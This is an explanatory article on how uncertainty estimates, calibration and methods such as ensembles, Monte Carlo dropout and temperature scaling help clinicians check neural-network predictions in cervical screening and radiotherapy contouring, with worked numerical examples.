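# Using uncertainty estimates to explain and check a neural network's decisions in safety-critical use

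## What an uncertainty estimate tells the person checking a prediction

A neural network is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis. An uncertainty estimate is any number, set or map that accompanies the output and indicates how likely it is to be wrong. Engineers add these estimates where mistakes are serious and a person can take over the doubtful cases. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of the requirements that practitioners start from. A hospital may want the network to draw outlines on a computed tomography (CT) scan only when it is 99.5% certain of them. A factory may want doubtful products to go to a human inspector, so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 leave the plant with a defect. Both requirements allow some errors, provided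 that most errors come with a warning.

Cervical screening is an example in which the network's output is a diagnosis. A cytopathologist (a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells) checks a Pap smear for abnormal cells from the cervix. Most slides in a screening programme are negative, so a network that could clear the clearly negative ones would leave the cytopathologist more time for the rest. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained networks for this task on 917 images of single cells, each to be classified as normal or abnormal.

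Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and the healthy organs near it on a scan, so that the treatment plan can aim the dose at the tumour and spare the organs. Networks now draw many of these outlines by segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent), as inside or outside the organ. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* cites studies that link inaccurate outlines of healthy organs to more side effects. Dosimetrists, who work out the dose plan, and radiation oncologists therefore review the network's outlines before they are used, as *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes. The same paper points out that hospitals usually test such software with scores that do not show where on the scan the network is confident, such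 as Dice, which measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. An uncertainty map, an image that shows an uncertainty estimate for each pixel or region, is meant to provide this information.

### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score for each possible answer. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. With two answers and scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of answer 1 is

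p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the Pap smear network gives a cell a score of 3 for "abnormal" and 1 for "normal". Then the probability of "abnormal" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. The highest probability is called the network's confidence because people read it as the probability that the prediction is correct, as the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) does. Predictive entropy instead measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers. For two answers, it ranges from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1 bit, when the probability is evenly split. For the cell above, it is about 0.53 bits. An outlining network can do the same calculations at every voxel.

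This arithmetic does not compare the 88% with how often the network is right. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) stress in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on medical imaging, that softmax produces probabilities for every input, including inputs quite unlike the training data. The probabilities of "normal" and "abnormal" will add up to 100% even if the image is of a speck of dust.

Training can also make a network overconfident. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Gheiji and colleagues note that it pushes up the score of the correct answer without directly forcing the probability to match how often the network is right. This is consistent with the standard result, which Valdenegro-Toro also gives, that average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, because that result concerns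 the average over the whole population of images. A large network can memorise the labels of a few hundred training images and then lower its penalty on them by inflating its scores. If the gap between the two scores above grows from 2 to 4, the confidence rises from 88% to 98% and the penalty falls from 0.13 to 0.02, even if the network has learned nothing more about cells.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, for a very common class of networks, confidence can grow arbitrarily high on inputs far enough from the training data. The proof is sound, but how much it matters in practice is open to dispute. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) points out that many of the far-off inputs in the usual low-dimensional illustrations are training examples multiplied by a large number. For an image, that would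 mean the same picture with brighter pixels, and a confident answer to a brighter picture is not obviously a mistake.

Despite these arguments, plain softmax confidence does well in tests. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many ways of scoring how far to trust an image classifier, and the simple softmax score performed best overall. They took this result as a criticism of how researchers had evaluated more elaborate methods. Softmax confidence is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone building a display, but it has a dangerous weakness. It can fail silently, which means that a wrong output comes with low stated uncertainty. Segmentation networks have the same weakness, and Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad (2026), in *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment*, name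 overconfident predictions in anatomically ambiguous regions as an obstacle to clinical use.

### Noisy scans and unfamiliar patients

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Korreman and Ren (2025) give examples of both in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*. A patient breathing or swallowing during the scan blurs the edge of an organ, which creates aleatoric uncertainty. A tumour that has grown into the spine creates epistemic uncertainty if the training set held hardly any such tumours. They add that aleatoric uncertainty tends to appear in individual voxels along unclear boundaries, while epistemic uncertainty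 tends to affect a whole patient or a whole part of the scan.

A high uncertainty estimate is a reason to check a prediction, but it does not show whether checking will help. That depends on why the network is uncertain. If a tumour's edge is blurred, an oncologist may be no better than the network at locating it, and two oncologists may well draw it differently. If the network is uncertain because its training data included few tumours in the spine, an oncologist who has seen several may find the tumour easy to identify.

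The labels themselves can be ambiguous. *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026) reports a manual review of odd cases from a network that predicts whether a patient will respond to chemotherapy. Many of the correct but low-confidence predictions were for patients close to the cutoff between "responder" and "non-responder", where the label is nearly arbitrary. Closeness to the cutoff could not explain all the confident errors, and the paper treats the rest as possible model failures that need targeted review.

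The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear. A coin toss is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, yet someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the two labels have a clear meaning only within a chosen model of the situation. Similarly, an edge too blurred to locate on a CT scan may be visible on a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan of the same patient.

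Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small construction to prove that whether more data reduces uncertainty can depend on where the data comes from. All the training data comes from one region, where the labels are random coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden bit determines every label. A network predicting a label in the second region has one bit of uncertainty. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce it, but one example from the second would remove it. Similarly, ten thousand more scans from a hospital's old scanner may teach a network nothing about what is peculiar to the new one, so a claim that more data would help is incomplete unless it specifies where the data will come from.

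*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because of its contradictions. Korreman and Ren argue that the split is often only approximate and that one combined estimate may serve clinicians better. That seems right for most displays. The two terms are useful for thinking about where doubt comes from, but a display that shows them in separate colours needs evidence that the separation is accurate.

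### Calibration and ranking

A network is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so a cytopathologist cannot use a single slide to check whether the network's 80% is accurate.

Ranking is a different property. An estimate ranks errors well when wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual numbers are. An estimate can have either property without the other. Imagine two networks that each label 100 cells and get 80 right:

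| Network | Number of cells | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 99% | 80 |
| B | 20 | 90% | 0 |

Network A is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because it gives every cell the same confidence. An expert who can recheck only 20 cells might as well choose them at random. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on language models, warns about this pattern, in which a model gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Network B is badly calibrated. It gives 20 answers 90% confidence, so 18 of them should be right, but all 20 are wrong. Even so, sending every cell below 95% to the expert catches every error.

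Albzour and Lam found a milder version of this split in real networks. They compared the better of two small networks with an ensemble, meaning separately trained networks whose outputs they averaged. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy. The ensemble was less well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.034 against 0.025 for the single network, but it ranked its predictions better. To measure ranking, they calculated the error rate among the most confident predictions for every possible fraction kept, then averaged those rates. The average was 0.0022 for the ensemble and 0.0045 for the single network. When the images were sorted from most to least confident, the single network made its first error after 18.3% of them and the ensemble after 72.8%.

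The last comparison is striking but fragile, because one confident mistake ends an error-free run, and the researchers could tell where the run ended only because they had the true labels. The ensemble also called more abnormal cells normal, 14 against 10, which is the more dangerous mistake in screening. And the dataset has 675 abnormal cells and 242 normal ones, whereas a screening laboratory sees mostly normal cells. These limitations don't affect the distinction between calibration and ranking, though. A larger benchmark, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), covered many kinds of medical image and also found that good calibration doesn't reliably indicate whether a confidence score picks out the misclassified cases.

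Some confidence ratings neither match a model's performance nor vary much between cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three general-purpose models that accept both images and text. Each model rated its confidence on a five-point scale. The ratings did not match how often dermatologists agreed with the diagnoses. They also varied little across the 318 cases, with averages between 4.1 and 4.2 and a standard deviation of at most 0.5. A clinic that referred only the low-confidence cases would miss the cases that the dermatologists found hard.

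Which property matters depends on how the estimate is used. If the system only sorts cases into a queue for review, ranking matters most, and the reviewer doesn't need to see a number. But if a doctor weighs a "90%" against the risk of a biopsy, predictions marked 90% have to be right about 90% of the time.

### Uncertainty and saliency

Many displays already include another overlay, the saliency map, which highlights the input features that influenced the output. On a Pap smear, it might highlight the nucleus of the cell. People can easily confuse it with an uncertainty map, since both can appear as a coloured layer over the same image. But an uncertainty map marks areas where the answer may be wrong, while a saliency map can highlight the nucleus just as strongly when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right.

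A saliency explanation without an uncertainty estimate can itself mislead the person checking a prediction. Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025), in *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, warn that explanations can be convincing but incorrect. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that common explanation methods explain only the model's top answer without accounting for its uncertainty, so a neat explanation may make a near-guess seem more reliable than it is.

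Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability through uncertainty*, classify uncertainty estimation as an explanation technique that gives "local and model-specific explanations", meaning that each one concerns one prediction by one particular model. Valdenegro-Toro calls a confidence score a simple explanation, on the grounds that a model errs because it is uncertain and lacks the knowledge it needs. Silent failures are an exception, because the model is wrong but confident. A confidence score best explains the decision to refer a case to a person, which people tend to overlook. If a cytopathologist asks why the network referred a slide to her, "the confidence was 62% and the threshold is 90%" is a complete answer. If she asks why the network called the cell abnormal, the score shows only how strongly the network favoured that answer, not its reasons. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in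 *Getting a CLUE*, designed a separate method to identify what in an image makes a network unsure.

### Three senses of "more robust"

People who add uncertainty displays often hope to make a system more robust. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight concepts of robustness in 274 publications, including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, new hospitals and deliberate attacks. All eight describe the model itself, not how a doctor and the model work together, which is what an uncertainty display affects.

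Robustness of the model means that the network makes fewer errors when the data in use differ from the training data (a distribution shift), for instance because the hospital bought a new scanner. Robustness of the estimate means that the uncertainty estimate still flags the errors after such a shift. A network can have a robust estimate without being robust itself, since its accuracy may drop on the new scanner while its confidence drops on the scans it gets wrong. Robustness of the team means that the person and the model together make fewer harmful errors, which only an experiment with people can measure.

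Displaying an uncertainty estimate can change the robustness of the team of person and model, but not that of the model itself, because the output and the estimate already exist. The method that produces the estimate may well affect the model, since an ensemble gives somewhat different answers from a single network, but any gain or loss would be the same without the display.

An uncertainty estimate can help a person catch more of a model's errors, or it can lead them to miss more. Designers want appropriate reliance, in which the person follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. The danger is overreliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. Suppose an outlining network makes 50 harmful errors in 1,000 scans, and an oncologist who checks every scan with equal care catches 30 of them. She is then given an uncertainty map that flags 30 of the 50 errors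 and misses the other 20, which are called silent failures. With the map, she catches 27 of the flagged errors. If she checks the unflagged scans as carefully as before, she also catches 12 of the silent failures, for a total of 39. If she skims the unflagged scans because their maps look clean, and catches only 2 silent failures, her total is 29, one fewer than without the map.

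## Computing the estimate

How many silent failures get past the person checking depends partly on how engineers compute the uncertainty estimate. They can read it off one network's output, run the network many times, or train several networks and compare them. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, released a software package of such methods and compared them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These are their results for five common methods:

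| Method | Source of the estimate | Average error among kept images | Unfamiliar images ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Spread of one network's probabilities | 7.3% | 78% |
| Predicted variance | Extra outputs for the expected spread | 8.2% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many runs of one network with random units off | 7.9% | 78% |
| Deep ensemble | Several separately trained networks | 6.5% | 82% |
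| Evidential network | Amount of evidence that one network outputs for each class | 9.3% | 74% |

The error column shows the error rate among the remaining images, averaged over steps that each removed the most uncertain ones. The last column shows the probability that a photograph unlike the training data gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%.

Of the other four methods, only the ensemble left fewer errors than the plain network. Part of its lead probably comes from better predictions, since averaging several networks usually also improves accuracy. Training the ensemble took about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. The comparison used photographs of everyday objects, not CT scans, so a hospital would have to repeat it on its own images.

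### Softmax confidence and entropy

A classification network's softmax probabilities give both confidence and predictive entropy at no extra cost. The formula for entropy is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of answer k. With two answers, confidence and entropy always rank cases in the same order, so it makes no difference which of them decides the cells that a cytopathologist sees first. With three or more answers they can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit, while 50%, 25% and 25% have an entropy of 1.5 bits, although the confidence is 50% in both cases. Confidence is the better choice if the reviewer only needs to know whether the top answer is right. Entropy is more useful if she has to rule out every alternative.

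Neither number shows why the probability is spread out. A blurred image of a cell and a sharp image of a cell type missing from the training data can both get a probability of 50%.

### Networks that predict their own variance

Some networks output a measurement instead of a class, such as the diameter of a tumour. Softmax doesn't apply to measurements, so engineers give the network two outputs: the predicted value μ and a variance σ², which is the squared error to expect. Valdenegro-Toro gives the usual training penalty for a case whose true value is y:

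log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ².

The network learns to estimate variance without variance labels on the training scans, because the penalty is higher when the variance is too low or too high. Suppose a prediction is off by 4 mm. The penalty is 16 with a variance of 1, 3.8 with a variance of 16, and 4.8 with a variance of 100. It is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. The network can't compute its error on a new scan, so it learns to predict the average squared error for scans that look similar, which is low when edges are sharp and high when they are blurred.

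For classification, the network can output a mean and a variance for each class's raw score. The program then draws many sets of scores from the distributions these define, applies softmax to each set and averages the probabilities.

The extra output needs almost no computing. But Sicking and colleagues note that learning the value and its variance together typically makes the predictions somewhat less accurate, at least on the training data. A more serious weakness is that the variance reflects the errors the network made during training. If the network has nearly memorised its training scans, those errors are small, and the variances will be too small for new patients. The network also has not learned what variance to give for a scan unlike any in the training set. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents that also reviews older methods, cites a study in which the predicted variance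 stayed constant on unfamiliar inputs.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. They run the same image through the network T times, with different units off each time, and average the resulting probabilities:

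p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ.

Each run in effect uses a slightly different network. The more the individual results pₜ vary, the higher the uncertainty. The mathematical justification treats each run's weights as a sample from an approximate distribution over the weights that would fit the training data.

Thirty runs take about thirty times as much computing as one, but the hospital trains and stores only one network. Sicking and colleagues mention a version that needs less computing because it applies dropout only in the last layer, so the program has to repeat only that layer.

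A weakness of the method is that the spread depends on a setting that the engineer chooses. Suppose a raw score is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ from the units in the previous layer. If dropout removes each contribution with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the score is

p / (1 − p) × Σᵢ cᵢ².

Valdenegro-Toro gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for p. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the variance nine times as large for the same contributions, without changing what the network has learned. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so more data can reduce the variance only by changing the contributions. This fits a comparison Valdenegro-Toro describes, in which several methods learned a noisy sine curve from training sets of different sizes. As the training set grew, the spread from dropout stayed about the same, while an ensemble's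 shrank. On a two-class problem, however, dropout's uncertainty did fall with more data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks, typically five. Engineers train them on the same images with the same settings but start each from different random weights, so each learns a different solution. The networks' predictions tend to agree on images like the training data and differ on other images. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and the differences between the networks' predictions serve as an uncertainty estimate.

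*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" but adds that their advantage narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks properly.

Five networks need about five times the training, storage and computing of one. Attempts to reduce this by sharing weights between the networks have had mixed results. In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, two such designs, BatchEnsemble and SubEnsemble, had average errors of 8.8% and 9.8%, both higher than the single network's.

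Even a full ensemble can give a low uncertainty estimate for a wrong answer, because its members all learn from the same labels. If the outlines in the training set put the edge of an organ 3 mm too far out, all five networks will learn to put it there and will agree with each other.

### Splitting the entropy

Five networks can give an average of 50% because each is unsure or because they disagree. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating these two kinds of uncertainty separately, compares the networks to a group of doctors who may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or may each be sure of a different one.

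A short calculation separates the two situations. Let pₘₖ be the probability that network m gives to answer k, and let p̄ₖ be the average over all M networks. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ.

Since p̄ₖ is the average of the pₘₖ, the factor in front of the logarithm can be written out:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ p̄ₖ.

The average entropy of the individual networks is

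A = −(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ pₘₖ.

Subtracting A from H(p̄) leaves

D = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂ (pₘₖ / p̄ₖ).

So the total entropy is the average member entropy plus D. The inner sum in D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one network's probabilities are from the average. It is never negative, and D is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. D is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network, or how much learning the true answer would reveal about which network to believe. The same formulas work for Monte Carlo dropout, with runs in place of networks.

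With two networks and two classes, the split looks like this:

| Network 1, probability of "abnormal" | Network 2, probability of "abnormal" | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The top two rows both have an average of 50% and a total entropy of 1 bit, so they would look the same in a display of total entropy. In the bottom row, the networks are 30 percentage points apart, but the disagreement is only 0.09 bits, which would barely show on a map whose colour scale runs from 0 to 1 bit.

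The choice of formula matters too. Hofman and colleagues also measured uncertainty as one minus the highest probability. The disagreement term in this version is zero whenever all the networks give the same class the highest probability, as in the bottom row. With this version, a deep ensemble trained on small photographs gave an unfamiliar photograph higher uncertainty than a familiar one 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the entropy version.

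For measurements, the total variance is similarly the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted values. If two networks predict diameters of 20 mm and 26 mm, each with a variance of 4 mm², the average variance is 4 mm² and the variance between the predictions is 9 mm², so the total is 13 mm².

### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to make a similar distinction in a single run. In place of probabilities, it outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, which can be zero or any positive number. Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, set out the formulas. With K classes, the total strength is

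S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1).

The belief in class k is eₖ/S. The vacuity, which is the share of the total that no evidence supports, is K/S. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. The predicted probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S, which is the belief in that class plus an equal share of the vacuity.

Suppose a network sorts cervical cells into normal, mildly abnormal and severely abnormal:

| Evidence | Strength S | Beliefs | Vacuity | Probabilities |
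|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 93%, 3%, 3% |
| 9, 9, 9 | 30 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

A cell with evidence of 9 for every class and a cell with no evidence get the same probabilities, so softmax could not distinguish them, but vacuity can. Jeong and colleagues call conflicting evidence, as in the middle row, "dissonance", and they draw maps of both vacuity and dissonance. They favour evidential networks because these need only one run of one network instead of an ensemble.

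Critics of the method doubt that its evidence values measure how much evidence there is. A training image has a class label but no label for how much evidence there should be. If cells that look a certain way are equally often normal, mildly abnormal and severely abnormal, evidence of 9, 9, 9 predicts those frequencies perfectly, but so does 999, 999, 999. The vacuity is 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse problems of this kind in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* and find that the resulting measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative, not absolute.

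Epistemic uncertainty about familiar kinds of input should shrink towards zero as the training set grows. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) found that it stayed almost constant in the evidential networks tested even as accuracy rose, and proved that even unlimited data would not remove it.

Some researchers have responded by fixing a fault in training. In common designs, an image that produces zero evidence also produces no learning signal, so the network can't learn from the images where its uncertainty is highest. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) replaces the function that converts raw outputs into evidence and adds a penalty that restores the signal. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) analyzes the same fault further. These fixes help the network learn, but they don't show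 that vacuity tracks a lack of training data.

A hospital may need only a relative measure of uncertainty, since this can still put the doubtful cases first in the queue. The ImageNet results give little support for using the evidential network this way, because it did worse than plain softmax both at rejecting errors and at spotting unfamiliar images. A display should therefore not label vacuity as "too little training data" unless its makers have tested that interpretation on their own network.

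### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Researchers often read disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty and average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, but this reading may not hold in general. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) helped popularize this kind of reading. In its experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on images far from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. If this held in general, a display could show an oncologist whether a doubtful outline was due to a blurred scan or an unusual patient.

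*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains why the entropy split can't guarantee this. The irreducible part of the uncertainty is the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data. The average member entropy only estimates this from networks trained on limited data, and it can be far off. Five poorly trained networks might all give a probability of 50% for a cell that any cytopathologist would recognise. The split would then attribute all the uncertainty, one bit, to noise in the image, although more training would remove it.

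Tests have found the two estimates hard to tell apart. *Position* cites an ensemble trained on ImageNet in which they were almost perfectly correlated. It also cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic estimates did, and that epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones did. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) attributes such correlations to computing both numbers from the same predicted probabilities. On an easy image, for example, every network gives nearly 100% to the same class, so both numbers are close to zero.

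A correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong, though, because the true quantities may be correlated as well. A rare kind of tumour may also be hard to see. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore built a test in which they knew the truth. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the values to predict from known kinds of function, with known noise. This let them work out which functions were still plausible given the training data. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the extra squared error to expect across those functions:

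variance of the plausible values + (average plausible value − prediction)².

Disagreement between networks can estimate the variance, but it does not measure how far the networks' shared prediction is from the average of the plausible values. Suppose the plausible diameters of a tumour average 26 mm with a variance of 4 mm², and five networks all predict 20 mm. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the square of the 6 mm gap, or 4 + 36 = 40 mm², but the disagreement is zero.

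Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods and found rank correlations between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty of 0.16 to 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order. For aleatoric uncertainty, the range was 0.42 to 0.86. Every method tracked the variance of the plausible values better than the full epistemic uncertainty, and an evidential network was again among the worst. But the methods mixed the two kinds of uncertainty less than earlier work had suggested. In an ensemble of neural networks, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, while the true noise and the true variance had an average correlation of 0.42. These tests predicted measurements from tables of numbers, so they don't contradict the near-perfect correlation on ImageNet. A network that predicts a measurement has a separate output for the variance, which a classifier lacks because it outputs only probabilities.

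Training the two estimates on different targets can separate them further. *Structural Separation* uses one part of the network to predict the model's errors and another to predict how ambiguous the label is. On five datasets, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also found that its epistemic estimate tracked errors, and that its aleatoric estimate tracked human disagreement only where the training data recorded it. This limits who can use the approach, since a hospital with one expert outline per scan has no record of where experts differ.

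For organ outlines, a simpler method may be enough. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared 19 combinations of aleatoric and epistemic methods on three datasets. Deep ensembles consistently did best, and the paper concludes that an ensemble of ordinary softmax networks is enough for most purposes. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty may not help even with choosing which images to label next, where epistemic uncertainty ought to matter most. Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty generally did at least as well for that task. These findings strengthen the case for giving clinicians one combined estimate.

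### Language models

A language model writes free text, so there is no fixed list of answers over which to calculate entropy. The simplest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes very little extra computation, but the reply is itself generated text and may barely vary from case to case, as with the skin images. Another method is to generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the wording, and count how often they agree. A plain count treats "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Hofman and colleagues include in their package, avoids this by using a second model to group answers with the same meaning and calculating the entropy over the groups. If eight of ten answers mean one thing and two mean another, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, even if all ten use different words. This method requires generating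 ten answers instead of one and comparing their meanings. It cannot detect a silent failure in which the model makes the same mistake all ten times, because the entropy is then zero.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends most on whether the user can train the network. A hospital that buys outlining software usually can't retrain it. If the software provides its probabilities, the hospital's engineers can calculate confidence and entropy, or correct the confidence using their own labelled scans. They can also build prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. They can use Monte Carlo dropout only if the developer trained the network with dropout and lets them leave it on after training. If the software returns only an outline, the hospital has to ask the vendor for an estimate.

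For a team that trains its own network, computing power is the next limit. In radiotherapy planning, there is time for five networks to process a scan, but a car approaching a pedestrian may hit them before five networks have run in turn. Running the networks in parallel saves time but needs more hardware. When neither time nor hardware is available, a well-calibrated single network is a sensible choice, with a variance output if it predicts measurements. Sicking and colleagues suggest keeping the original network to check whether adding the uncertainty estimate has made the predictions worse.

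The choice of method also depends on which errors the team fears most. Softmax entropy or a predicted variance may be enough if the main danger is ambiguous input, such as blurred edges or overlapping cells, but an ensemble is the stronger option for unfamiliar input. Another option is deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which uses a single network and compares an image's internal features with those of the training set. On ImageNet, DDU was slightly better than softmax at detecting photographs very different from the training set (80% against 78%), but worse with photographs that resembled the training categories (68% against 78%).

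None of these methods will reliably reveal a systematic mistake in the training labels, because the network learns the mistake as if it were correct. To check for one, the team has to compare the network's outlines with ones drawn independently by other experts.

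## Calibrating confidence and building prediction sets

Someone has to check the confidence estimates from any method against cases with known answers. The network must not have trained on these held-out cases, because an overconfident network can look calibrated on images it has memorised.

### Measuring calibration

The usual way to check calibration is to sort held-out predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a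 point far from the diagonal may represent a few predictions or thousands.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Here is the calculation for 200 predictions:

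| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident network could also have an ECE of 0.10.

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

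Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A right answer at 0.95 contributes only 0.0025, while a wrong one contributes 0.9025. Lower is better. Suppose the network had given the same 200 answers with different confidences:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2125 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |

Like Network A earlier, the constant 0.70 is calibrated but useless for finding errors. It has the same ECE as the bottom row, which also separates the safer group from the riskier one, but a worse Brier score. The Brier score can also be misleading on its own, because it combines calibration and ranking. The top row has the worst Brier score, although its confidences rank the cases exactly as well as the bottom row's do. Anyone judging a display should therefore ask for the ECE, the Brier score and a separate measure of ranking.

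### Temperature scaling

If the check shows a problem, the simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax. With two answers, the formula becomes

p₁ = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T)).

Scores of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.95. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 gives 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 0.82. The answer stays the same, because dividing by a positive number never changes which score is highest. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it.

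The engineer tries different temperatures on held-out labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues report that this takes a fraction of a second. The engineer then needs a second held-out set to test the result, because the temperature will look better than it is on the cases used to choose it. If the 200 predictions came from a two-class network, a temperature of 2 would lower the 0.95 confidences to about 0.82, the 0.65 confidences to about 0.58, and the ECE from 0.10 to about 0.02.

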